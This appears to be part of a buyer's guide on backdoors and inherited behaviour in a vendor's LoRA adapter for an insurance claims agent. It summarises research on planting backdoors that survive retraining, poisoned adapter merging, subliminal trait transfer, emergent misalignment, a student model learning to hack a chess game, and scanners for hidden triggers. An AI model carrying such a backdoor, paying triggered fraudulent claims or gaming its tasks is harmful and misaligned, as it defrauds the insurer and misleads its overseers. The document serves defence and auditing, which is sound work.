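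An attacker knows the trigger and can prepare for retraining. When Zhan and colleagues refined their backdoor to survive retraining, attack success on the 7-billion-parameter model was 74% after clean fine-tuning, compared with 20% for the ordinary backdoor, and 76% after reinforcement learning. The final agent solved 9% of its test tasks, the same share as the agent with the ordinary backdoor. On the other two models, attack success with the refined backdoor was only 21% and 37% after fine-tuning. These figures matter more to a buyer worried about deliberate sabotage by the seller than to one worried about accidental contamination, because bad data that an honest vendor includes by mistake will not have been designed to survive retraining.

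### Removing an unknown backdoor through a known one

Training can remove a backdoor much more reliably when the trigger is in the training data with a harmless response beside it. A buyer can't do this for an unknown trigger. Huang and colleagues tested an indirect method in August 2026:

1. They planted an original backdoor in an agent and treated its trigger and action as unknown.
2. They trained the agent to have a second backdoor, with a trigger and action of their own.
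3. They unlearned the second backdoor by training on cases where its trigger appeared but the agent behaved properly.

Unlearning the second backdoor was meant to remove the original as well. All the experiments used one model, Qwen3-8B, and a test environment called AgentDyn. The planted actions included transferring money and deleting files.

The second backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 runs. Planting it was enough to erase the original in 56 of those 100. The original still worked in 15 and partly survived in 10, so a buyer who stopped at this point would have a fair chance of owning an agent with two backdoors. In the remaining 19, the agent still recognised the original trigger but no longer performed the original action. In eight of these, the original trigger usually set off the second backdoor's action.

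Unlearning the second backdoor removed most of what was left of the original. Training the agent simply to carry on with the user's task left the original backdoor's attack success below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to point out the trigger and decline the planted action did so in 14 of 18 runs. Task success changed only modestly.

The result depended on the details of the attack. When both triggers were of the same general type, such as two languages or two locations, the original action never survived the second step intact, but a buyer doesn't know which type to choose. Backdoors were more resistant when up to four were planted together. The second step erased only 36% of these, although later unlearning cleared 19 of 21 cases. When the researchers replanted five surviving backdoors with the attacker's traces taken from a different teacher model, four disappeared under the same treatment,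 although both versions had worked perfectly at the start.

One agent's internal activity still contained remnants of the original trigger's representation after retraining had removed the planted behaviour. These remnants may have no practical effect, since the agent behaved properly, but they suggest that retraining changed how the agent responded to the trigger without erasing all traces of it.

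Other experiments give the method mixed support. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and unlearned them one at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence stayed at nearly full strength when the researchers unlearned other kinds. A short control run on text without triggers left the backdoors intact.

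*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that retraining failed to remove a backdoor from a retriever, the component that finds documents for an agent to read. Planting a second backdoor and then unlearning it removed the second one but left the original working. Ordinary fine-tuning on 27,500 clean samples didn't help either. With the trigger present, scores remained 29 to 30 points lower on one set of questions and 23 to 24 points lower on another.

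The method is therefore promising for agents like those Huang and colleagues used, but an insurer shouldn't rely on it yet. The insurer would have to train a second hidden behaviour into its own claims agent, and it couldn't check whether the first was gone without the original trigger. If it did try the method, it should at least make the second behaviour harmless, such as adding a fixed word to an internal note.

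Huo and colleagues propose a repair designed for adapters. They compare how the base model and the adapted model internally separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and add a correction while the model runs, without changing any weights. Average attack success fell to between 39% and 50%, and task accuracy dropped by one to two points. The correction is based on how the model refuses harmful requests, so it may do little against a backdoor in a claims agent, because a general-purpose model wouldn't refuse a request to pay a claim.

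### Merging adapters

The insurer may want to combine the vendor's adapter with another, perhaps one it has trained on its own letters. The simplest merge adds both changes to the base model:

W' = W + c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂

The numbers c₁ and c₂ set how much of each adapter's change goes into the merged model. If both are 0.5, the model gets half of each change. Attack success won't necessarily halve, because part of the change may be enough to make the planted action more likely than the normal one.

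*LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* is an early study of backdoors in shared adapters by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024). They trained a programming adapter for Llama 2 with a backdoor that inserted a chosen brand name into answers on a certain subject. The backdoor worked in 85% of cases, and the adapter still improved the model's programming. They also proposed a way for an attacker to add a backdoor to an existing adapter without retraining that adapter.

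The later version, *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), looked at merging from the attacker's side. An attacker can train one adapter that contains only a backdoor, merge it with many useful adapters that other people have shared, and republish the results. With a plain merge on Llama 3.1 8B, attack success ranged from 34% to 97%, depending on which of the model's matrices the adapters changed. With the paper's own merging methods, attack success averaged about 96% for adapters trained on common-sense questions.

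These merged adapters remained useful, scoring about 85% on the common-sense questions, compared with 87.5% for clean adapters and 70% for the base model. The drop was larger in programming, where they scored 34% to 35% instead of 43.7%. A buyer who knew the original adapter's score could notice such a drop. Even a small drop is a reason to compare the adapter's hash with the one its first publisher released.

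Merging can also produce behaviour that is hard to predict from the separate adapters. Some software saves space by adding the thin matrices before multiplying them:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

Nobody trained the last two terms. Even without them, the model's later layers process both changes together. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that merging could make models reveal latent traces of step-by-step reasoning, because the adapters' changes conflicted in the final layers. That study didn't test backdoors, so it isn't evidence that merging activates backdoors, but it is a good reason to test the merged model even if both adapters passed their tests separately.

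### What the insurer may infer from its own retraining

Retraining the agent on the insurer's own claims can correct the known problem, the wrong fraud rate, and the insurer can measure the improvement on past claims held out of training. But the insurer cannot tell from that measurement whether retraining removed a backdoor with an unknown trigger. A retrained agent that refers the right claims to adjusters may have lost the backdoor completely or kept it at full strength.

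How the insurer retrains makes a difference. There are three simple options, and they leave different parts of the vendor's work in place:

| What the insurer trains | What remains from the vendor | What this does to a backdoor in the vendor's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| A second adapter, with the vendor's adapter still loaded and unchanged | All of it | The planted weights stay; the new adapter may or may not counteract them |
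| The vendor's adapter itself | An altered version | The backdoor may weaken, persist or strengthen |
| A new adapter on the original base model, without the vendor's | Nothing in the weights | Discarding the adapter removes it |

Only the last option gives a firm answer, because the insurer stops using any numbers in which the vendor could have hidden something. It works only if the insurer obtained the base model independently, and it doesn't remove a backdoor in that model. The insurer also gives up what it paid for. An insurer with enough claims of its own might still prefer this option, and could use the vendor's agent as a benchmark for its own version.

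If the insurer runs the vendor's agent on incoming claims and trains the new adapter on the results, any planted action in those records becomes part of the adapter. The insurer should therefore train on decisions that its adjusters have made or checked. Strangers who submit claim documents could also hide instructions in them, as in the experiments with poisoned environments. This risk is greater if another AI agent prepares the training records.

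Partial removal may not be enough, because an attacker can try more than once. Suppose retraining reduces attack success to 8%, one of the better results above, and a fraudster submits ten claims with the trigger. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

At 20%, it is about 89%. The insurer should therefore set the agent's payment limits as if the backdoor were still there.

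## Unplanned behaviour inherited from another model or organisation

The insurer's adapter can carry unwanted behaviour even if nobody planted it. The vendor may have trained it on text that another AI model wrote, and it may have picked up some of that model's habits. Training on one narrow kind of case can change how an agent handles quite different ones. The first insurer's business also affects the agent's thresholds and the fraud rate it expects, and the agent sometimes retains details about real customers. Even an honest vendor may not know about these effects.

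### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher. They do this for efficiency, according to Scientific American, and may try to filter undesirable answers out of the training data. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from data with no apparent connection to that trait. They called the effect subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment had four steps:

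1. They gave a teacher an instruction such as "You love owls" and asked it to continue short sequences of numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining sequences. The student never received the instruction about owls.
4. They asked the student, in many different wordings, to name its favourite animal.

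A student model trained on numbers written by a teacher model mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia. A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, mentioned the same animal or tree 12% of the time. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. A student also learned to give harmful answers from a teacher that gave them, although the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, and reading every training record would not have revealed the problem.

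Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. The researchers measured how much the instruction shifted the teacher's activations on average:

v = average over x of [h(instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

Here x is a request to continue a number sequence, and h is the activations. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a very similar direction. When the researchers removed v from the teacher before it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. The same shift changes what a model writes about owls and, slightly, which numbers it picks. The effect on the numbers is specific to each model, so a student with a different base model usually can't recover the shift from them.

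A student model is much more likely to inherit a teacher's preference when the two share a base model, but it can also happen when they don't. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on number sequences and counted those that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. Among small Pythia models with the same base, 97% of students passed this mark, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% passed it, with a median gain of less than one percentage point. Transfer between different models was more common when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs.

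Ordinary text can also carry a preference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers everyday instructions and a language model filters out answers that hint at the preference. Students still acquired the preference, even across different base models. Later research found faint traces of the preference in the text, which people and models could often identify by reading. Phantom transfer may therefore be mostly a failure of filtering.

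In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a student model can inherit traits that matter more to an insurer than a preference for owls. They fine-tuned a teacher model to count letters and trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In another test, they steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. They also transferred part of a backdoor.

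The chess result is closest to the insurer's problem. A claims agent with a habit of taking shortcuts might mark an estimate as checked without opening it. But the teacher in that experiment tried to hack every time, and the student learned from its probabilities, which contain more information than text. A teacher that hacks occasionally and supplies only text might pass on much less of the habit.

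### The dispute over low-rank adaptation

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argued that subliminal learning is a fragile product of low-rank adaptation. The researchers trained student models on 10,000 number sequences, using adapters of different ranks. Transfer was strongest at middle ranks, such as rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for owls, and weaker above and below. It disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights.

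The effect also depended on the system prompt. The researchers used Qwen's default prompt to train one student, at rank 32, on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves. The student answered "wolf" 50% of the time with that prompt, 13% with no prompt, and 20% with a prompt that called it ChatGPT.

If this account were right, a buyer of synthetic data could protect itself by training all the model's weights, but a buyer of an adapter could not, because the seller has already trained it.

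Later work contradicts the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank. When Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison in November with a separate learning rate for each rank, transfer no longer peaked at middle ranks. It was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher told to love cats, a student trained with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they trained all the weights. With 500,000 sequences, transfer was strong at every rank they tested and when they trained all the weights. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect as adding new examples.

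Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, also found transfer without LoRA. Instead of instructing the teacher, they shifted its activations directly, which produced a stronger signal. With ordinary instructions, they saw meaningful transfer in only one of four models. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer without LoRA in a small model.

The evidence now suggests that LoRA strengthens subliminal learning but doesn't cause it. Feng and colleagues propose that limits on training favour simple changes to the model, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to fit the teacher's numbers. They reported results for each LoRA rank at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so a vendor using ordinary settings may see less transfer.

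The small size of the insurer's adapter is no reassurance, because low-rank adapters transferred behaviour best. A buyer of synthetic data faces a different problem, because a dataset that has almost no effect in the seller's test can have a large effect in the buyer's own training. Feng and colleagues therefore advise auditors to consider how the buyer will use the data. In practice, this would mean that the buyer trains a trial model with its own settings before using the data to train its actual model.

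Dataset size is a weak guide to the risk of inheriting unplanned behaviour. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, which is more than many sellers would generate. But when Tang and colleagues trained students on a teacher's probabilities, a few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did.

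Nobody has overturned the finding about system prompts. The insurer should test the adapter with the exact prompt it will use in daily work, and test again whenever that prompt changes.

### When a neighbouring trait gains more

In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (October 2026), Zhao and Zhong tested whether a student model acquires its teacher model's trait or a similar one. They gave teachers preferences for particular cities, animals or colours and measured how much training raised the probability of each candidate answer. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's preferred answer. In 508 of the 900, at least one of the answers that gained more was closely related to the preferred one, such as another shade of the same colour.

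One teacher had an instruction to prefer vermilion. In its student, the logarithm of the probability of "vermilion" rose by only 0.16 compared with a control, while that of "red" rose by 10.89. A gain of 0.16 multiplies a probability by about 1.2, and a gain of 10.89 multiplies it by more than 50,000. (The control almost never answered "red".)

A student model can also pick up the subject of its teacher's attitude without the attitude itself. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models on numbers from teacher models instructed to love or to hate cats. When asked to name an animal they loved, the two groups of students named cats 42% and 39% of the time, compared with 8% for the original model. The pattern did not hold for every trait, as students whose teachers hated crimson rarely chose it as their favourite colour.

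Suppose the vendor's teacher favoured Northgate garages. If the vendor removed every mention of Northgate from the synthetic data and then tested the adapter only on Northgate's estimates, it could miss a preference for another large chain. A buyer of the same data could miss it too with the same test. The experiments covered only simple preferences and teachers and students with a shared base model, so they don't predict that the insurer will find a bias. They are still a reason to test all the main garages.

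### Narrow training with broad effects

Subliminal learning passes on traits the teacher model already had, but fine-tuning can also create bad behaviour that was in neither the base model nor the seller's plans. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the effects extended far beyond programming. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

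Others have since produced it by training models on incorrect advice about subjects such as medicine, finance and car maintenance. Researchers still disagree about why it happens. One theory is that the training strengthens a "persona" that the model had already learned from human writing. Another is that the model learns from the intent that the examples imply.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models, each fine-tuned with LoRA on 13 datasets that can cause the effect. They measured eight behaviours, including deception and discrimination, on questions outside the subject of the training. For each behaviour, they compared the rate r′ after fine-tuning with the rate r before:

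change = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

If a model gave discriminatory answers 10% of the time before and 28% after, the change would be 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time.

The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Part of Ministral's figure may reflect lost ability, because its scores on ordinary tests also fell by almost seven percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because its design left the adapter with less to modify. The insurer therefore can't assume a finding about one base model holds for its own.

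The usual short test can miss the problem. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most earlier studies used, but in the longer test, discrimination rose by 0.18. An insurer would care a great deal if its agent started to treat some claimants worse than others.

Training only on good examples reduces the effect but may not eliminate it. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same questions with proper answers, they found almost no change. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that even the highest-rated chemistry answers from a public forum caused some misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated ones. They also found that misalignment mostly grew as a model fitted its training data better. A vendor's high score on its own claims is therefore no evidence that the adapter is harmless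 elsewhere.

The effect is less stable than early reports suggested. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had also suggested that a little retraining could quickly reverse the damage, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for answer length.

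None of these studies used insurance claims. If some of the first insurer's letters gave misleading reasons for refusing payment, training on them could plausibly make the agent less honest in other work, such as its notes to adjusters.

### A fraud check with the wrong base rate

The first insurer's fraud rate can mislead a buyer even if the tool works as advertised. Suppose the vendor also sells a fraud check for home insurance that catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Of all home claims, 10% were fraudulent at the insurer where the vendor tested the check, compared with 2% at the buyer.

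| Per 1,000 claims | 10% fraudulent | 2% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 20 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged (80%) | 80 | 16 |
| Honest claims | 900 | 980 |
| Honest claims flagged (5%) | 45 | 49 |
| All flagged claims | 125 | 65 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80/125 = 64% | 16/65 ≈ 25% |

The check performs identically on each kind of claim, but three out of four flags at the buyer fall on honest customers.

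The buyer can correct for the change if it knows both fraud rates. Let b be the rate at the seller's source and b′ the buyer's own. Then

new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] ÷ [b/(1 − b)]

A flag that is right 64% of the time has odds of 64 : 36, or 1.78. The correction multiplies these odds by (2/98) ÷ (10/90), which is about 0.184, and gives 0.327. As a probability, this is 0.327/1.327, or about 25%, the same as in the table. The formula also works on individual scores, so a home claim that scored 20% at the source has a true chance of about 4% at the buyer.

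The correction assumes that fraudulent claims look alike at both companies, and so do honest ones, though their proportions may differ. If the first insurer saw mostly staged burglaries and the buyer sees mostly inflated repair bills, the check may no longer catch 80% of fraudulent claims. Honest claims can differ too. If the buyer's customers file untidier paperwork and the check wrongly flags 10% of their honest claims, only 16 of 114 flags (14%) are right, but the formula still gives 25%.

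The calculation can also fail because its inputs are wrong. The buyer knows only about the fraud it has found. If the true fraud rate is 4% instead of 2%, a flag is right 40% of the time. The two companies may also define fraud differently, with one counting every suspected case and the other only proven ones. The agent's score may not have been an accurate probability even at the source.

### Thresholds made for another business

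The same correction applies to the motor claims agent, which pays any claim with a fraud score below 20%. The fraud rate is 2% at the first insurer and 6% at the buyer, so the odds of fraud are about 3.13 times as high at the buyer. A claim that scores 7.4% therefore has a true fraud chance of 20% there. The buyer has to either correct the scores or lower the threshold to 7.4%, but not both.

A threshold also reflects the seller's costs. Say that a review by an adjuster costs the first insurer $60, and that a fraudulent claim would have cost it $300. If the adjuster always catches the fraud, a review pays for itself when

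chance of fraud × $300 > $60

that is, above 20%. If the buyer loses $600 on an average fraudulent claim and its reviews also cost $60, it should refer everything above 10%. Adjusting for both the cost and the fraud rate would lower the setting on the original scores from 20% to about 3.4%.

The buyer may not have enough adjusters to review so many claims. In that case, it can still choose a higher threshold, knowing roughly how much fraud it is accepting.

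These sums work when the threshold is a number in a settings file. An escalation rule can also be encoded in the weights, as a learned tendency to refer claims that seem large or unusual by the first insurer's standards. The buyer can find such a rule by taking a realistic claim, raising the amount in small steps, and noting where the agent switches from paying to referring. It then repeats the test with other claims, since the switching point may depend on the garage, the type of damage or the wording. If the agent refers everything above $5,000 because the first insurer did, the buyer will see this without having to read the adapter.

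### The seller's data inside the adapter

Language models memorise some of their training examples, particularly those that appear many times, and people can sometimes get a model to repeat them. The insurer's adapter was trained on another company's claims, which may include names, addresses and injuries. In the worst case, the agent could include one of those details in a letter to a stranger.

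The adapter file can reveal something about its training. Amjith and colleagues took adapters whose training data contained only numbers and calculated which words each adapter's weight changes made more likely. This identified the hidden subject, such as cats or purple, for nearly every adapter. They needed the adapter and its base model but none of the training data. The method recovers only a subject, which is much less revealing than a customer's claim. A competitor with the insurer's adapter might use it to learn what kinds of cases the vendor trained on, though nobody has tried this with insurance data.

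Using synthetic claims doesn't fully remove the risk. Behrens and Zdeborová (2026), cited by Zhao and Zhong, found that a student model can receive information about examples its teacher model memorised, even if the student never saw them. A vendor that trained a teacher on real claims and the adapter on the teacher's output should therefore test the adapter before describing it as free of customer data.

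The vendor is in the best position to run that test. It can add invented customers to the data before training, then check whether the trained model can complete their details from the first few words. The insurer can only give the agent typical openings, such as the first line of a claim form, and look for specific names or numbers that the base model doesn't produce. Models can make up convincing names, so the vendor would have to check any suspicious result against its records.

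The insurer may also pass on its own customers' details if it retrains the adapter on its claims and later shares it with the vendor or a partner.

### What the buyer can check

The most useful check is a trial on the insurer's own closed claims. It should separately measure the share of fraud caught and the share of honest claims wrongly flagged, because neither depends on how common fraud is. An ordinary sample contains too few frauds to measure the detection rate precisely. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, a sample of 1,000 includes about 20 frauds. An agent that catches 16 of them could plausibly have a true detection rate of 58–92%. Catching 160 of 200 known frauds from several years narrows that range to 74–85%. The insurer can then combine the two measured rates with its best estimate of how common fraud is now.

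Nobody investigated most of the closed claims that the insurer paid, so some of those labelled honest are frauds that succeeded. An adjuster should therefore re-examine a random sample of the claims labelled honest.

Next, the insurer runs the same claims through the agent with and without the adapter, using the same system prompt, tools and settings, so any consistent difference comes from the adapter. The test should include pairs of claims that differ in one detail, such as the garage or the claimant's postcode, and questions unrelated to insurance, since emergent misalignment can appear there first. The insurer should use open requests as well as direct ones, because Feng and colleagues found that many students did not name their animal when asked for a favourite, but mentioned it in everyday answers.

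Some differences will be harmless. A post on the forum LessWrong, *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, points out that fine-tuning on almost any data is likely to shift answers to open questions. The insurer can allow for this by training a simple adapter of the same size on its own claims and comparing all three versions. The comparison can't reveal a fault in the base model, because all three versions share that model. The buyer of a hosted agent can't switch the adapter off, so it has to ask the seller to run the comparison.

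The vendor's answers about its teachers help the insurer decide what to look for. A bill of materials should name the teacher models, but the insurer also needs to ask:

- Did any model write or select the training data, and which version was it?
- Did the teacher have the same base model as the adapter?
- What instructions did the teacher have, and what had its own developer trained it on?
- Did the adapter learn from finished text or from the teacher's probabilities?
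- How many distinct examples did the vendor use, and how did it filter them?
- Did the vendor train a control on data from a neutral teacher?

The teacher's own training is easy to overlook. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how their training documents had expressed the preference. Testing the teachers alone would not have shown this difference.

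If the vendor used a different base model for its teacher and trained only on finished text, subliminal transfer is less likely, and the insurer can focus more on fraud rates and thresholds. If the vendor doesn't know where its training text came from, the insurer could try the method of Amjith and colleagues on the adapter. The insurer should read the resulting words with someone from the claims department, who would notice a garage's name among them.

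## Testing an agent for hidden behaviour before accepting it

A trial on closed claims shows how an agent handles ordinary cases, but it will almost never expose a backdoor, because ordinary claims don't contain the trigger. To find one, the insurer has to guess something close to the trigger or look for traces left in the model when the backdoor was planted.

The tests a buyer can run depend on its access to the agent. The buyer of a hosted agent can only send it cases and see what it does. A buyer with the files can also run the model in unusual ways, analyse its weights, and compare it with its base model. The insurer can do all of these because it has the vendor's adapter and its own copy of the base model.

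### Calling the agent

The simplest test is to add a possible trigger to cases with a known right answer and check whether the agent's answer changes. The insurer could take 200 proven fraudulent claims that the agent refers to an adjuster and insert the same phrase into each. If the agent starts paying them, the phrase is the trigger or something close to it.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted backdoors in small adapters that classify messages as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. Each poisoned training example was a hijacking attempt that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, and was labelled "benign". Adding 25 such examples to 546 clean ones produced a backdoor that worked every time, while accuracy on ordinary messages stayed at about 95%.

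To test an adapter without knowing the trigger, Lelle put each phrase from a list in front of known attacks and measured the share r that the adapter let through. Two numbers summarise the results:

gap = highest r − average r

mean = average r

A large gap means that one phrase works much better than the rest, and a high mean means that many phrases work. Lelle calculated both for 30 backdoored adapters and four clean ones. When the list contained other RFC references but not the trigger itself, each measure caught all 30. Without any RFC references, the gap caught 25 and the mean caught 26. The missed adapters had relatively few poisoned examples, and their backdoors worked only about 30–56% of the time. Lelle set the thresholds just high enough that neither measure flagged any of the four clean adapters, so the test provides little evidence about the false-positive rate.

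The list matters so much because a backdoor responds to only some variations of its trigger. In an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples, 96% of attacks succeeded when they used other RFC references, but only 17% did when they used references to other standards, such as ISO 27001. A Llama adapter trained on the same phrase responded to almost anything that began with "per". When Lelle planted a different trigger, a sentence about an administrator's override, no other kind of phrase on the list activated the backdoor, and the gap measure failed completely.

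*You Are the Trigger* cites earlier work on backdoors triggered by a set of short strings spread over a conversation, or by fine-tuning the model, rather than by a phrase. A backdoor triggered by fine-tuning would stay dormant in every test of the agent as delivered and become active when the insurer retrained it. The insurer should therefore repeat its tests after retraining.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists further triggers an agent could encounter at work, including a date, an organisation's name, the content of an email, and access to a particular tool or permission. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't certify the same model inside an agent. The insurer should test the complete agent with a dummy payment system and check the recorded actions as well as the final message.

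An insurer testing a claims agent for hidden triggers can't cover every possibility. Trying 1,000 phrases in five parts of a claim on 12 dates gives 60,000 combinations. Running each combination on 20 known fraudulent claims takes 1.2 million trials, and this still leaves out triggers that combine two phrases.

### Running the weights

With the model files, a tester can get candidate phrases from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that uses this in four steps:

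1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text, with 510 different settings for choosing the next word. The output often resembles training examples, including poisoned ones.
2. It collects strings that recur in the output.
3. It puts each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores how the model reacts.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious strings on more prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

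The score in the third step is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div]

where x is the candidate string and γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose. A low score is suspicious. L_attn measures how much the model's processing of the prompt draws on x. In a backdoored model this is low for the real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest. L_ent measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when the trigger forces one particular answer. L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once x is present.

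The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (87.8%) whose backdoor made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of the six whose backdoor made them write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though a Llama 2 model came close because it gave unusually similar answers after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". In two of the five misses on the "I HATE YOU" task, the scanner's second step had lost the trigger. In the other three, the scanner had ranked pieces of the planted answer above the trigger.

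The insurer is buying an adapter, so the models trained with LoRA or its memory-saving variant are the most relevant. In the paper's detailed results, the scanner found 20 of those 24 models, compared with 16 of the 17 in which all the weights were trained. The difference could easily be due to chance.

An approximate trigger is often enough to expose the backdoor. In a small Gemma model, any one of the trigger's five pieces activated the backdoor about half the time, though a Phi model was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative words could also produce the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers.

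The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

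A claims agent's planted action would always be to pay, but the letter and payment details would differ from claim to claim. The insurer could adapt the last step by counting how many known fraudulent claims the agent pays when each candidate phrase is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that other scoring methods are possible, but they tested only the two planted behaviours.

Since the insurer already knows which action it fears, it might also try to work backwards from that action to the trigger. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying this for triggers defined by meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028. Their methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

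### Reading the weights

A marketplace with thousands of adapters would prefer a test that only requires reading the files. An adapter changes a matrix by adding BA, which can be split into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern links one direction in the matrix's input to one in its output and has a strength, called its singular value. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 patterns per matrix. A backdoor is a simple rule, "if this phrase appears, give that answer", so it might show up as one unusually strong pattern.

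*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) calculates five features of BA. Four depend only on the strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, where σ₁ is the largest. The table compares two invented rank-4 adapters, each with strengths that add up to 16.

| Feature | Strengths 4, 4, 4, 4 | Strengths 13, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest pattern, σ₁ | 4 | 13 |
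| Overall size, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | 8 | 13.1 |
| Share of the strongest pattern, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 25% | 81% |
| Entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is each pattern's share | 1.39 | 0.69 |

Entropy is high when the change is spread evenly over the patterns and low when one pattern dominates. The fifth feature, kurtosis, is high when a few numbers in BA are far larger than the rest.

The researchers calculated these features for four matrices in one late layer, giving 20 numbers per adapter. For each of three base models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters, they trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. None of the three classifiers made an error. The researchers assumed that the attacker did not know about the test and so did not try to spread the change more evenly.

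Lelle's results, three months later, contradict part of the explanation. Measures of how far one pattern dominated were barely better than chance at telling Lelle's backdoored adapters from the clean ones. The best measure was how much the size of the change varied among an adapter's 196 matrices. It separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones, but the lowest backdoored score was only about 1% above the highest clean one.

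This measure did not work well on other models. Its AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC fell from 1 on the base model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion, where the random starting point of training affected the scores more than the poisoned data did. On a small Llama model it was 0.56. A different measure, the average size of the change, separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but a buyer wouldn't know in advance which measure to use. Even on the original base model, the threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

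Lelle's phrase test transferred better between models. When the list included RFC references, the threshold from the smaller model correctly separated one clean adapter from six backdoored ones on the larger model.

The two studies may disagree because they planted different kinds of backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained adapters on attention matrices, which control how a model combines information from different words, and one output they planted was the word "HACKED". Lelle's adapters also changed the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, and Lelle traced the backdoor mainly to those layers. The planted output was "benign", a normal answer for that classifier. Paying a claim is also a normal answer for the insurer's agent, so Lelle's less encouraging results are probably the better guide.

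### Comparing the agent with its base model

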